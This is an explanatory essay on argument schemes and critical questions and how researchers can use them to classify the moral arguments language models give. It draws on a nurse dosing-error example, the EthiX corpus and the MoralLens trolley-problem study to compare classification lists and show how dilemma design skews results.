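# Classifying the moral arguments that language models use to defend their positions

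## What argument schemes and critical questions are

An argument scheme is a common pattern of inference, such as the step from what an expert asserts to what is probably true. Argumentation theorists, who study how people give and challenge reasons in ordinary language, have collected several dozen of these patterns, each with a short list of standard objections called critical questions. Philosophers developed the schemes to analyse editorials, court cases and everyday conversation. Researchers now also apply them to large language models, which will defend a position on almost any moral question. Sorting those defences by scheme helps researchers describe how a model argues, whether or not they agree with it, and identify objections a critic could raise.

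### Conclusions that hold until someone objects

In the first worked example in the handbook *Argumentation Schemes* (Walton, Reed and Macagno, 2008), two hikers are in Banff. One points at some tracks, says they look like bear tracks, and infers that a bear has passed along the trail. Walton and colleagues call this a presumptive or defeasible argument, meaning that a reasonable person accepts its conclusion for now and withdraws it if contrary evidence turns up. They treat such arguments as a third class, separate from deductions and statistical generalisations. The hiker's inference is not a deduction because tricksters could have planted the tracks, and it does not generalise from a sample.

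Presumption works by shifting the burden of proof. Someone who grants an argument's premises must either accept its conclusion provisionally or raise a critical question. Raising one shifts the burden back to the arguer, and the argument loses its support until the arguer answers the question adequately.

With a valid deduction, by contrast, anyone who accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion contradicts themselves. It is not always obvious which kind of argument a text contains. *Justification of Argumentation Schemes* (Walton, 2005) discusses an example from a logic textbook: if a defendant's lawyer is good, he will go free; his lawyer is good; so he will go free. The textbook treats this as strictly valid, but Walton reads the "if" as a rule with exceptions, since the other side may have an even better lawyer. Many moral generalisations also have exceptions. For example, "keep a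 friend's secret" is a sensible rule, but it doesn't cover every secret.

### Argument from expert opinion

Suppose a nurse discovers that a colleague gave a patient the wrong dose of a drug. The patient was not harmed, and the colleague begs the nurse not to report the error. Should the nurse report it?

Before deciding, the nurse may want to make sure that the dose really was harmless, and the natural way to settle that is to ask someone qualified. The inference the nurse would then draw is argument from expert opinion. In Walton's version E stands for the expert, D for a field of knowledge and A for a proposition:

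- Premise: E is an expert in D.
- Premise: E asserts A.
- Premise: A falls within D.
- Conclusion: A is plausibly true.

This scheme has six critical questions, which the table applies to two invented arguments. In the first, the hospital's senior pharmacist, who has read the chart, says that this dose could not have hurt this patient. In the second, a friend of the colleague remarks that "experts say" reporting harmless errors makes wards less safe.

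| Critical question | The pharmacist on the dose | "Experts say" reporting backfires |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is E? | Qualified, senior and in practice | The friend cannot name anyone |
| Field: is E an expert in the field of A? | Yes, dosing is a pharmacist's subject | Unknown |
| Opinion: what exactly did E assert? | That this dose could not have hurt this patient | There is no statement to check |
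| Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable? | No stake in the case, no history of carelessness | Unknown |
| Consistency: do other experts agree? | A second pharmacist gives the same limit | The friend cites nobody else |
| Backup evidence: does E have evidence? | The chart and the published dose limits | None offered |

The pharmacist's argument passes the critical questions, though a blood test the next morning could still overturn it. The friend's argument fails the first question. *On a razor's edge*, a paper on evaluating appeals to experts, lists failing to name the expert among the most common faults in everyday arguments of this type.

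The failure removes one reason to doubt that reporting makes wards safer, but it does not prove that reporting does. *On a razor's edge* uses the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between rebutters, which give a reason to think a claim false, and undercutters, which break the link between a claim and the reason for it. An unanswered critical question is usually an undercutter. Similarly, if an object looks red and I then learn that a red lamp is shining on it, I lose my reason for calling it red, but it may still be red.

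Some critics think the scheme is weaker than its supporters believe. Logic textbooks long listed the appeal to authority as a fallacy, and the philosopher Moti Mizrahi has argued that arguments of the bare form "E says A, therefore A" are weak even when their premises are true, because experts do only slightly better than chance. *On a razor's edge* replies that one should question the expert rather than accept or dismiss the opinion on trust alone. This seems to me only partly right, because the questions reveal a field's poor record only if somebody thinks to ask about it, and laypeople are often reluctant to question an expert at all.

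Another difficulty is that each critical question invites sub-questions, and Walton concedes that nobody has shown where the questioning must end. He proposes that the endpoint depend on the stage of the dialogue, so an appeal to an expert stays open until the discussion reaches its closing stage. Godden and Walton (2007), in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*, add that each question tests a necessary condition for a good argument (relevant premises, acceptable premises, or enough support for the conclusion). An argument can pass every question and still fail, because the list covers only the common ways to fail. They were answering Robert Pinto, who doubted that merely asking a question always shifts the burden of proof.

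### From Aristotle to the handbook

Aristotle's *Topics* and *Rhetoric* list general principles, called topics, from which a speaker can build arguments. One topic is that if being more A is more B, then A is B. A moral argument built from it is that since doing greater injustice is a greater evil, doing injustice is an evil. Cicero reduced the list to twenty, and Boethius reorganised it for the medieval logicians. According to Macagno, Walton and Reed's 2017 survey *Argumentation Schemes*, the topics fell out of favour during the Enlightenment, when the dominant view was that only deduction and the inductive reasoning used in games of chance were rational.

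Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca revived the subject in *The New Rhetoric* (1958, in English 1969). Earlier writers had often seen the topics as devices for inventing arguments, but they used schemes to analyse and evaluate arguments in everyday and legal talk. In a 1963 doctoral thesis at Northwestern University, Arthur Hastings supplied the format that later authors follow. Hastings wrote out the premises and conclusion of each type of argument, made one premise a general rule with exceptions, and attached a set of critical questions. The thesis had little influence for years, but Walton used its format for 26 schemes in 1996. The 2008 handbook collects 65 schemes, or 96 by the count of its publisher, Cambridge University Press, depending on how one treats subtypes. Other lists exist, including one with only three basic schemes.

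### Moral argument as practical reasoning

Walton's *Ethical Argumentation* (2003) applied this approach to ethics and analysed ethical justification as defeasible argument within a balanced dialogue. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) builds a test for language models on this idea. It summarises the view as holding that moral argument is a kind of goal-directed practical reasoning, best judged case by case, with one party challenging and the other defending.

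Practical reasoning has its own scheme. In its simplest form, the premises are that I have a goal G and that doing A is a means to G, and the conclusion is that I ought to do A. Macagno and colleagues list five critical questions for it, all of which apply if the nurse's goal is to keep patients safe. Does the nurse have another goal that conflicts with this one, such as loyalty to the colleague? Would another action reach the same goal, such as persuading the colleague to own up? Which option is most efficient? Can the nurse carry it out? What side effects would follow, such as the colleague's dismissal? A closely related scheme, value-based practical reasoning, adds the premise that the agent's values support the goal. Here the value would be the wellbeing of patients.

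In a review of *Ethical Argumentation*, Arthos reads the book as a corrective for analytic philosophers who still approach ethics with axiomatic logic, and says rhetoricians will find its methods familiar. Walton's model treats conventional views, popular opinion and community values as legitimate premises, which people hold tentatively and revise as the discussion brings up new information. But if both parties share a bad premise, neither may think to question it, and the argument will seem better than it is after the dialogue.

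### One verdict, several arguments

Here are four short defences of reporting the error.

- By consequences: if the nurse reports the error, the hospital can find its cause and prevent the next one, which may not be harmless. So the nurse should report it.
- By rule: hospital policy requires staff to report every dosing error, and this was a dosing error. So the nurse should report it.
- By expert opinion: the hospital's head of patient safety, who has investigated such errors for twenty years, holds that staff should report the harmless ones too. So the nurse should report it.
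- By fairness: last month the ward reported a newly hired nurse for the same mistake. It would be unfair to spare this colleague, so the nurse should report it.

If one model gave the first defence and another gave the second, a survey that recorded only verdicts would count them as agreeing, but different critical questions apply to their arguments. In *Towards an Argument Scheme Classification for Ethical Reasoning*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil list three for an argument from good consequences: how likely the consequences are, what evidence supports the prediction, and whether bad consequences would also follow. If nobody at the hospital read the reports, the first model's argument would fail but the second's would stand. If the policy exempted harmless errors, only the second model's argument would fail.

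The value an argument appeals to is also distinct from its scheme. Patient safety can appear in the first three defences, as the result of reporting, the purpose of the policy, or the subject of the expert's career. "Fairness" likewise names a value, not a pattern of inference. The fourth defence moves from one case to a similar one, so one labeller could call it an argument from analogy, while another, noticing the word "unfair", could call it an argument from values. Groarke (2009), reviewing the 2008 handbook, warned that readers can often fit one informal argument to several schemes, depending on how they interpret it.

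Groarke also noticed that the handbook has no scheme for a plea much like the colleague's, that we should excuse a mistake because people make mistakes. He suggested calling it the argument from fallibility, with critical questions about whether the person is contrite and whether the circumstances excuse the act.

An argument's scheme also doesn't determine which moral theory it resembles. A defence that cites a rule may sound Kantian, but a utilitarian can cite the same rule because following it produces the best results. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) varies the theory while holding the situation fixed to build training material for a model. It draws 185 candidate dilemmas from four classical works of literature. A logic solver confirmed that 156 of them involve two duties that can each be fulfilled, but not both together. Pairing each of the 156 with five frameworks (Kantian, utilitarian,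 virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory) gave 780 prompts. The framework specifies which considerations the model should favour, but the model can still argue from a rule, an analogy or an authority.

A model's verdict can also fail to match the quality of its moral explanation. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), which grades models' moral explanations by stage of moral development, found that some models gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices.

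### Arguments with missing parts

The four defences above are unusually complete. A model might write only "Report it, because next time someone could get hurt." This is an enthymeme, an argument with a premise or the conclusion left unstated. The missing premise is presumably that reporting makes the next error less likely, and adding it makes the sentence an argument from consequences.

Sometimes the conclusion is missing. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues take the statement that access to legal abortion improves the health and safety of pregnant people, and add the conclusion that pregnant people should have the right to choose abortion before classifying the whole as an argument from positive consequences. Another option is to ask the speaker to fill the gap. *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (2024), by the same three researchers, includes an invented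 dialogue in which a person proposes making abortion illegal because it ends a life early. The machine replies "So?", and the person states the missing premise, that all humans have a right to life.

This risks being circular. Pinto objected that analysts can recognise a scheme only after they have filled in the missing premises, so the scheme cannot have guided them in doing so. Godden and Walton partly agree, and treat the choice of scheme as a hypothesis. The analyst checks it against the wording and the context, and drops it if the arguer would reject a premise that the scheme requires. This check is easy for "next time someone could get hurt", but two careful readers may well fill in different premises for a paragraph that mentions policy, harm and trust together.

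### Reasoning, justification and training

A language model can produce two texts that may contain argument schemes. Its reasoning is the text it generates before the verdict, either in a separate channel or as a visible chain of thought. Its justification is the defence it then presents to the reader. Henselmans and colleagues classify the two separately because they can contain different arguments. In the nurse's case, for example, the reasoning might be mostly about the colleague's distress and the risk to future patients, while the justification mentions only hospital policy.

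A scheme label describes the reasoning a model writes, which may not show what produced the verdict. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) reviews evidence that chains of thought can misreport the factors behind an answer, and that answers can stay the same after experimenters cut short or corrupt the chain.

Training also shapes both texts. A model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of writing. It then goes through post-training, which commonly includes supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with example answers and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. In preference optimisation, raters (people or another model) rank several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. Some developers train the model directly on the rankings.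 Others first train a reward model, a network that predicts the raters' choices, and use its scores to train the language model.

Neither method requires anyone to choose an argument scheme. But if the example answers mostly weigh one value against another, the model may learn that way of arguing as well as the content, and if raters like answers that discuss consequences, it may produce more of them.

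## Choosing the list of argument types

A labeller can only pick from the types on the list, so the choice of list affects the results. If the list has an entry for weighing values but none for fairness, labellers will record a model that keeps appealing to fairness as one that weighs values. The available lists differ in length and origin, and some classify arguments by moral content and ignore the pattern of inference.

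### Walton's catalogue and two short lists drawn from it

The longest list is the compendium in the 2008 handbook. Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, counts 104 schemes in it, made up of 60 main schemes and 44 sub-schemes. Some, such as the argument from the arbitrariness of a verbal classification, are seldom relevant to moral dilemmas. Lumer also counts 49 schemes that have no critical questions, so they are of little use to a researcher who wants to test arguments as well as sort them.

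Henselmans and colleagues chose in advance the thirteen argument schemes they considered most relevant to moral deliberation. Two appeal to what others think (expert opinion and popular opinion) and two to other cases (example and analogy). Five concern goals, values and results: practical inference, value-based practical reasoning, argument from values, argument from consequences and slippery slope. The remaining four are argument from need for help, argument from distress, argument from established rule and argument for an exceptional case. If none of these fitted, the judge model could choose from about forty-five more.

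Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, in *EthiX*, let the arguments decide. They took arguments from 22 debates on Kialo, a moderated debate site, and labelled them with Walton's schemes. They found 45 schemes, nearly half of them fewer than ten times, and kept the eight most common. The resulting corpus has 686 arguments:

| Scheme | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Example | 120 |
| Values | 118 |
| Positive consequences | 96 |
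| Cause to effect | 87 |
| Expert opinion | 81 |
| Negative consequences | 78 |
| Alternatives | 56 |
| Analogy | 50 |

A list made this way reflects the peculiarities of its corpus. Personal attacks are rare in this one, and Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues think this is because Kialo focuses attention on claims rather than the people making them. A list drawn from another site might have included ad hominem arguments.

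The two short lists have five types in common: expert opinion, example, analogy, values and consequences, which *EthiX* splits into positive and negative. *EthiX* has no entry for rules, exceptions or any form of practical reasoning. Yet value-based practical reasoning accounts for roughly seven in ten of the arguments that Henselmans and colleagues classified. A classifier trained on *EthiX* would have to label those arguments as something else, probably values or positive consequences. Anyone who compared the two sets of results would see a large difference in how models argue, much of it caused by the differences between the lists.

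The choice of list can change the label of even a single sentence. One sample argument from values in *EthiX* is that, in the trolley problem, many believe it is wrong to kill the five people on the track even if they have done terrible things. "Many believe" could equally signal an argument from popular opinion, a type that is on the list of thirteen but not on the list of eight.

### Four schemes for deciding what to do

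Most defences of a moral verdict end in a recommendation, and four schemes cover the commonest ways of reaching one.

| Scheme | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Value-based practical reasoning | The agent has goal G. The agent's values support G. Action A is a means to G. | The agent should do A. |
| Argument from values | The agent judges value V to be positive (or negative). A positive value is a reason to commit to a goal, and a negative one is a reason not to. | V is a reason for the agent to commit (or not to commit) to goal G. |
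| Argument from consequences | If the agent does A, good (or bad) consequences will follow. | The agent should (or should not) do A. |
| Argument from established rule | Actions of type A are the established rule for the agent. If so, the agent must do A unless the case is an exception. | The agent must do A. |

The types of argument differ in what they conclude. An argument from values concludes that there is a reason to adopt a goal, and someone still has to show that a particular act serves that goal. For example, "Honesty matters, so the nurse should report the error" skips the step of showing that reporting the error serves honesty. An argument from consequences supports the act directly, but without establishing what makes the consequences good.

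Value-based practical reasoning combines an argument from consequences with an argument from values. In a longer version, from work on computer models of argument, an agent in circumstances R should perform action A to bring about new circumstances S, which achieve goal G, which promotes value V. In the nurse's case, R is the unreported mistake, A is reporting it, S is the hospital knowing what happened, G is preventing the next error, and V is patient safety. Without V, the scheme is close to an argument from consequences, and without A and S, it is close to an argument from values.

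### One paragraph, several schemes

Here is an invented answer of the kind a model might give about the nurse:

> The nurse should report the error. Patients need to be able to trust staff to be honest about mistakes, and hospital policy requires a report for every dosing error. Reporting also gives the ward a chance to fix the cause before somebody is hurt. Staying silent would also be unfair, because the ward reported a new nurse for the same mistake last month.

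Each reason naturally fits its own scheme, but a labeller who supplies a goal and a value can also classify it as value-based practical reasoning.

| Reason | Most specific scheme | Rewritten as value-based practical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Patients need honest staff | Values | Goal: be open about mistakes. Value: honesty |
| Policy requires a report | Established rule | Goal: comply with policy. Value: accountability |
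| The ward can fix the cause | Consequences | Goal: prevent the next error. Value: patient safety |
| The ward reported the new nurse | Analogy | Goal: treat staff alike. Value: fairness |

The rewriting works because almost any reason for an act can be restated as a goal ("comply with the policy"), and almost any goal serves something people value. It works less well for appeals to experts, because an expert's word supports a claim rather than supplying a goal.

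An argument from policy still holds even if nobody reads the reports, whereas an argument from consequences fails. Labelling the policy as a goal hides this difference. In doubtful cases, labellers can imagine that the act would achieve nothing further and ask whether the reason still counts. If it does, practical reasoning is probably the wrong label.

Henselmans and colleagues give two explanations for the dominance of value-based practical reasoning in their results. It matches Walton's view of ethics as goal-directed reasoning, and people naturally weigh actions against values when they face a dilemma. A third explanation is the list of schemes. The judge model had to label each text with its single most prominent scheme, and value-based practical reasoning is the only entry broad enough to cover the whole of a paragraph like the one above. It is unknown how much this adds to the total,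 but relabelling the same texts with that entry removed would give a rough estimate.

### Deriving the types from a few distinctions

Jean Wagemans, an argumentation theorist, built the Periodic Table of Arguments (2016) from three distinctions rather than from a collection of examples. The first is whether an argument relies on a source. Arguments that do are second-order, and the rest are first-order. The second distinction is between predicate and subject arguments. A predicate argument supports one statement about a thing with another statement about the same thing, as in "reporting is right because reporting prevents errors". A subject argument carries a statement over from one thing to another, as in "this error deserves a report because that one did". The third is whether the premise and the conclusion are each a statement of policy, value or fact, which gives nine pairings. Together,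 the three distinctions give 2 × 2 × 9 = 36 combinations.

In their poster *Debating Ethics*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil applied both systems to arguments from 22 Kialo debates. Most arguments fell in one quarter of Wagemans' table, the first-order predicate arguments. Those that Walton would call arguments from positive consequences were often classified there as having a policy conclusion and a factual premise. The nurse's argument from hospital policy seems to belong in the same cell, since "policy requires a report" is also a fact about reporting. If so, the table doesn't separate appeals to rules from appeals to results, the distinction that matters most to many moral philosophers.

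The researchers judged Walton's system more comprehensive and Wagemans' more practical. They planned to combine the two into a classification for ethical debates, and a 2022 paper in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* describes the same plan. For a study of moral arguments, Wagemans' periodic table is probably most useful as a check on labels chosen with another system. The labeller must write out the premise and conclusion before choosing a label, and the table separates the fairness sentence from the rest of the nurse paragraph by classifying it as a subject argument.

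### Schemes written for ethics

The argumentation researcher Nancy Green thinks the general schemes are too coarse for moral argument. In *An analysis of some ethical argumentation about genetically modified food*, Green studies a *Scientific American* feature that defends growing such food. One can analyse the feature's case as practical reasoning (the goal is to end hunger) and the opposing case as an argument from negative consequences (the crops reduce biodiversity). But in these schemes "should" means only that an act is sensible, which leaves open whether it is morally permissible or obligatory. The schemes also leave out the size and probability of an outcome. Each scheme covers only one side of the debate, so no step compares the two sides.

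Green's alternative is a Risk-Benefit scheme. In the version that concludes an act is permissible, the premises are these:

- The act has certain expected benefits, each with a magnitude and a probability.
- It has certain expected harms, each with a magnitude and a probability.
- The benefits outweigh the harms.
- No available alternative has greater utility.

A version for obligatory acts adds the risks of not acting. In a third version, an act is forbidden when its risks outweigh its benefits and some alternative is better. Another scheme covers compromises, which keep most of the benefits of an unworkable proposal while reducing its risks.

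Green leaves the method of weighing open, but quotes one minimum condition for taking a risk:

M(b) × Pr(b) > M(h) × Pr(h)

Here M is magnitude, Pr is probability, b is the benefit and h is the harm. Suppose reporting has a 2 per cent chance of preventing an accident that would do 100 units of harm, and a 30 per cent chance of getting the colleague suspended, which would do 5 units of harm. The products are 2 and 1.5, so reporting meets the condition. A model's answer may contain no such numbers, but a labeller who uses this scheme can see that they are missing, whereas the plain argument from consequences has no terms for them.

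Green later added schemes for deontological arguments, which rest on duties, rights or justice rather than results. In the simplest, argument from duty, the agent has a duty and doing X in the present situation amounts to fulfilling it, so X is obligatory. For example, if nurses have a duty to be truthful about patients' care, and reporting amounts to being truthful, a nurse must report. A critic can ask whether the situation is exceptional, whether a weightier duty or right applies, and how strongly X is linked to the duty.

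The complaint behind these schemes is that value-based practical reasoning treats duties, rights and utility all as "values", and so blurs kinds of moral justification that philosophers have distinguished for centuries. The four rewritings of the nurse paragraph support this complaint. Green concedes that an analyst could fit the missing features into the general schemes, but would have to add them by hand each time.

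Finer categories are harder to apply when an argument's moral conclusion is unclear. The *Scientific American* article never states its moral conclusion, so Green had to offer two readings, one that the act is permissible and one that it is obligatory. Labellers would face the same choice whenever a model writes only "the nurse should report it". If they guess, their labels for the finer categories will mostly reflect those guesses.

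### Where fairness goes

None of the thirteen schemes has fairness in its name, and neither does any of the 60 main schemes in Walton's compendium, though the compendium has entries for precedents, rules and exceptions. This is a little surprising, because Walton drew on the work of Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca, who discussed a "rule of justice" that calls for treating like cases alike.

With Walton's schemes, then, the last sentence of the nurse paragraph has to go somewhere else, and there are three plausible places.

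Under the values scheme, the argument is that fairness is good, which is a reason to aim for it, and that reporting serves that aim. This classification keeps the word "fairness" but leaves out the new nurse. The scheme doesn't prompt a critic to ask whether the two mistakes were really alike, which is the argument's obvious weak point.

Under *established rule*, the argument is that the ward reports dosing errors and this was a dosing error, so it should be reported. The earlier case is now only evidence that the rule exists, and the natural objection is that this case is an exception. The argument no longer includes the new nurse's complaint of unfairness. If the ward had reported nobody last month, that complaint would have no basis, but the argument from the rule would be just as strong.

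Under *analogy*, the argument is that the two cases are similar and reporting was right in the first, so it is right in the second. This keeps the comparison but changes what would settle the matter. An analogy supports reporting the colleague, while fairness only requires treating the two alike, which the ward could also do by withdrawing the report on the new nurse.

Green's argument from distributive justice, one of the deontological schemes, fits better. Its premises are that others have a right to the same treatment as some person with respect to a benefit, and that giving that person the benefit would be inconsistent with this right. The conclusion is that the person must not receive it. Here the benefit is the ward's silence, the person is the colleague, and the new nurse holds the right. The Risk-Benefit scheme has no premise about fairness, but one of its critical questions is whether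 the act distributes risks and benefits fairly. A labeller who used only Green's utilitarian schemes would therefore record fairness as an objection, not as a reason.

Some appeals to fairness don't compare two people. A model might say that the colleague deserves a hearing first, or that patients shouldn't bear a risk so that a member of staff can avoid embarrassment. Those sentences need other schemes. A table of how often a model uses each scheme could therefore fail to show a strong and consistent concern for fairness, because the appeals to it are spread over several labels.

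### Lists of moral reasons

A different solution is to list the moral considerations themselves. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) did this in their MoralLens framework, presented in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* They read about 100 model responses to trolley problems in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups, and drew up a list of eight consequentialist and eight deontological rationales. A seventeenth label, "other", is for rationales that fit none of these.

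| Counted as consequentialist | Counted as deontological |
|---|---|
| Life length: save whoever would live longer | Egalitarianism: treat everyone as moral equals |
| Number of lives: save the most people | Save the vulnerable: favour the more vulnerable |
| Future contribution: save whoever could do most for society | Save the underprivileged: favour the disadvantaged |
| Past contribution: save whoever has done most for society | Retributive justice: favour the innocent over serious wrongdoers |
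| Dependents: save whoever has more people relying on them | Appeal to law: follow existing law |
| Inspiration: save whoever would inspire others most | Pick randomly: let chance choose between equally valid options |
| Save the strong: favour the stronger, who are likelier to survive | Animal rights: count the wellbeing of animals |
| Hope: favour the weaker, so that everyone may survive | Favour humans: put people before animals |

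These labels capture differences between arguments that schemes leave out. Two models could both argue from consequences, one counting lives and the other counting careers, and both arguments would get the same scheme label. Schemes also separate arguments that share one of these labels. "Save the most people" could rest on a forecast, a rule in a triage manual or the word of an ethicist, and each is open to a different objection.

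The division of the rationales into two theories is less reliable than the rationales themselves. For example, a person might defend "save the vulnerable" as a duty to protect the weak, or because help does more good when it goes to those who are worse off, which is a claim about outcomes. In *Ethical Arguments For Moral Principles*, Lumer (2014) names both a utilitarian and a prioritarian criterion for adding up people's expected welfare in a consequentialist form of argument. The prioritarian criterion gives extra weight to the worse off.

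An example from Samway and colleagues shows the difficulty. Asked to choose between two homeless people and two executives, a model said a coin flip would be morally preferable, then favoured the homeless pair because they might lack the resources to recover from an injury. The response received four labels, all deontological (egalitarianism, save the underprivileged, save the vulnerable and pick randomly). Yet the model based its choice on a prediction about recovery. Under "Hope", the driver should also favour the weaker party, but that category is listed as consequentialist.

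"Past contribution" looks misplaced in the other direction. Saving a retired surgeon because of the lives she has already saved does not improve any future outcome. It rewards her for what she did, much as retributive justice, which counts as deontological, punishes a criminal for what he did. "Pick randomly" could be either deontological or consequentialist, since someone who cares only about results can accept a coin toss when the results are equal.

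These assignments matter because the study's main measure is the share of consequentialist rationales minus the share of deontological ones. Moving a rationale from one category to the other changes the measure by twice that rationale's share. When models reasoned before choosing, the average was 0.052, slightly on the consequentialist side. Reclassifying one consequentialist rationale that made up 3 per cent of the total would change the average to −0.008, slightly on the deontological side. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that some rationales could belong to either theory, and that their consequentialist category mostly captures act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its own results. Utilitarian arguments based on rules would often be misclassified as deontological.

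The list is also specific to the dilemmas it was made for. In the nurse's case, "appeal to law" could perhaps be stretched to cover hospital policy, and "egalitarianism" could cover the sentence about the new nurse. But honesty would fall under "other", and so would loyalty to the colleague, which a model might well give as its main reason for keeping quiet.

### Lumer's case for fewer types

The philosopher Christoph Lumer objects to how Walton built his catalogue. Walton collected common arguments, grouped them by content, and wrote up each group as a scheme. Lumer argues that if the function of arguments is to lead someone to a justified belief, their types should follow from the rules that make beliefs justified. In *Argument schemes an epistemological approach*, Lumer (2011) therefore derives a system of basic types from deductive logic, probability theory and utility theory.

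On this view, much of the catalogue's variety is superficial. Argument from bias and two variants of argument from rules all have the form "if p then q; p; so q". Other schemes look distinctive only because a premise is missing. Lumer's example is argument from position to know, which moves from "a well-placed source asserts p" to "p is true". With the added premise that such sources are right in the vast majority of cases, it becomes an ordinary argument from probability. Anyone can then ask whether that premise is true, without a special list of critical questions. *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, an earlier paper by Lumer, praises the catalogue's richness and closeness to real arguments but concludes that many of the schemes are fallacious by epistemological standards.

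Lumer recognises two main types of argument in applied ethics. A deontic argument derives an obligation from a general norm, the facts, and sometimes an interpretation of the norm. For example, staff must report dosing errors, this was a dosing error, so the nurse must report it. An axiological argument derives a value judgement about an act by identifying everyone it affects, estimating how good or bad it would be for each of them, and combining the estimates. The final step is deductive in both types. The hard part is justifying the norm or the method of combining the estimates, and an argument scheme can make that part easy to overlook.

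A related complaint is that the catalogue doesn't sort arguments by a single criterion. Expert opinion is defined by its source, slippery slope by its structure, and argument from distress by someone's plight. Types defined by different criteria are bound to overlap, and some even fall entirely within others. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues point out, for example, that argument from danger is a special case of argument from negative consequences.

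Defenders of the catalogue have several replies. The handbook contains a classification of its own schemes, though Lumer finds it unconvincing. Macagno and colleagues later proposed a system that divides schemes by successive two-way choices. They also treat schemes as modules, so that a complex argument uses a different one at each step. On that view, a paragraph may fit four schemes because it contains four steps, which would not be a flaw in the list. Lumer answers that nobody has applied the newer system to the full compendium.

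Another reply is that a list can work without a single principle if labellers ask their questions in a fixed order, as a botanist does with an identification key. In the key behind *EthiX*, the first question is whether the argument relies on a source. A defence that cites the hospital's head of patient safety therefore counts as expert opinion, even if the expert is predicting good results. The order is partly arbitrary, but everyone who follows it will choose between types in the same way when an argument fits more than one.

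Most importantly for a study of language models, Lumer asks which arguments are good, while a survey is meant to find out which ones models use. A type that fails Lumer's standards still belongs in the survey if models rely on it. Using only Lumer's two types would also hide many differences, since forecasts, appeals to need and slippery slopes could all count as axiological arguments. Lumer's criticism has more force when researchers score arguments by the critical questions for each type, because a catalogue drawn from common practice doesn't guarantee that answering those questions justifies the conclusion.

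### Coding the scheme and the value separately

The right list depends first on the purpose. *EthiX* is the natural choice for comparing models with people in online debates, because it includes labelled human arguments. Researchers who also want to question the arguments need argumentation schemes with critical questions. To learn which considerations sway a model, a list of rationales is better, provided it is based on the dilemmas being studied.

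Whatever the list's purpose, researchers can benefit from trying it on a few dozen answers before finalizing it. If most answers get the same label, that label is probably too broad, or the labellers need a stricter rule for using it. If many answers fit no label, the list is missing types. Researchers who change the list after this trial should apply the final version to new answers, so that they do not fit the categories to the results they report.

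Most surveys of moral argument should record each argument's scheme and the value it invokes. The thirteen schemes are a reasonable start, with two adjustments. Labellers should split a paragraph into its separate arguments before choosing schemes, and mark the main argument if the study needs a single label. They should also use value-based practical reasoning only for arguments that present the act as a means to a goal and tie that goal to a value. For all other arguments, they should use the most specific scheme that fits.

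A short list of values is enough. Green describes work by Kobbe and colleagues, who labelled online debates using Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that groups moral concerns under care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The nurse's case is a reason to add honesty, and medical dilemmas in general are a reason to add respect for a patient's choices. The list should also include "none stated", because a labeller can imagine a value behind almost any sentence.

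With this coding, the new nurse's case and another model's remark that everyone deserves the same rules both invoke fairness, but the first is an argument from analogy and the second an argument from established rule. The schemes still show how each argument works, and a count of the value tags shows how often a model appeals to fairness in any form. If such appeals are common, Green's distributive justice scheme could be added, since it would capture their logic better than analogy does.

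It is safer not to code consequentialism or deontology directly. A reader who wants that division can work it out from the two codes and argue about the doubtful cases, which is impossible if the labeller has already settled them.

Tagging each argument with both a scheme and a value leaves little data for each combination. Thirteen schemes and eight value tags make 104 combinations, so one argument from each of 200 dilemmas would give an average of fewer than two per combination. Researchers can report schemes and values separately for every model, and report combinations only for the few schemes that are common enough.

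## Choosing the dilemmas and the prompts

The facts of a dilemma limit which arguments a model can make, and the prompt affects which of those it does make. A model choosing between saving one person and saving five will probably talk about the number of lives, while a model choosing between saving a man and saving a woman will probably talk about equal treatment. This difference doesn't show that one model cares about results and the other about principles, because the dilemmas alone could explain it. A milder form of this problem arises whenever someone compares two studies that used different dilemmas.

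### Group size, age and gender in MoralLens

The MoralLens experiment shows how large this effect can be. Samway and colleagues wrote 640 vignettes based on their self-driving car dilemma, with one to five people in each group. The people vary in age, gender, social status (doctor, executive, criminal or homeless) and fitness (athlete or large person), and some vignettes leave these details out. Most models answered every vignette five times.

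A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled the rationales in each response. Its F1 score against human labels was 0.82 out of a possible 1, but the human sample was small. One graduate student labelled 64 responses and another labelled eight.

The study's measure, the consequentialist share of rationales minus the deontological share, runs from −1 to +1. When a response has several labels, the first gets a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. For example, if the judge lists "number of lives" and then "egalitarianism", the consequentialist share is 0.67 and the deontological share is 0.33, so the response scores 0.33.

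Every model scored higher when the groups differed in size than when they were equal. The average also depended on which feature the vignettes varied:

| Feature varied | Average score |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.364 |
| Fitness | 0.028 |
| Social status | −0.042 |
| Gender | −0.143 |

These averages are for models that reasoned before choosing. All four were higher when models were asked for their reasons afterwards. The averages for age and gender differ by 0.507, more than the largest gap the study found between an ordinary model and its closest reasoning counterpart (0.34). A researcher would call the same models consequentialist after using only the age vignettes and deontological after using only the gender vignettes.

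The vignettes partly determine which arguments a model can use. "Save the most people" cannot apply when both groups have two members, and "save whoever would live longer" is little help in choosing between a man and a woman of the same age. The result for group size is therefore weaker evidence of the models' moral outlook than it seems.

Samway and colleagues measured the models' capability with a general knowledge test. More capable models were more consequentialist when the groups differed in size and more deontological when the groups were the same size. Capability had no significant correlation with the score across all the vignettes (r = −0.23, p = 0.22), so a researcher who looked only at the overall average would have missed both trends.

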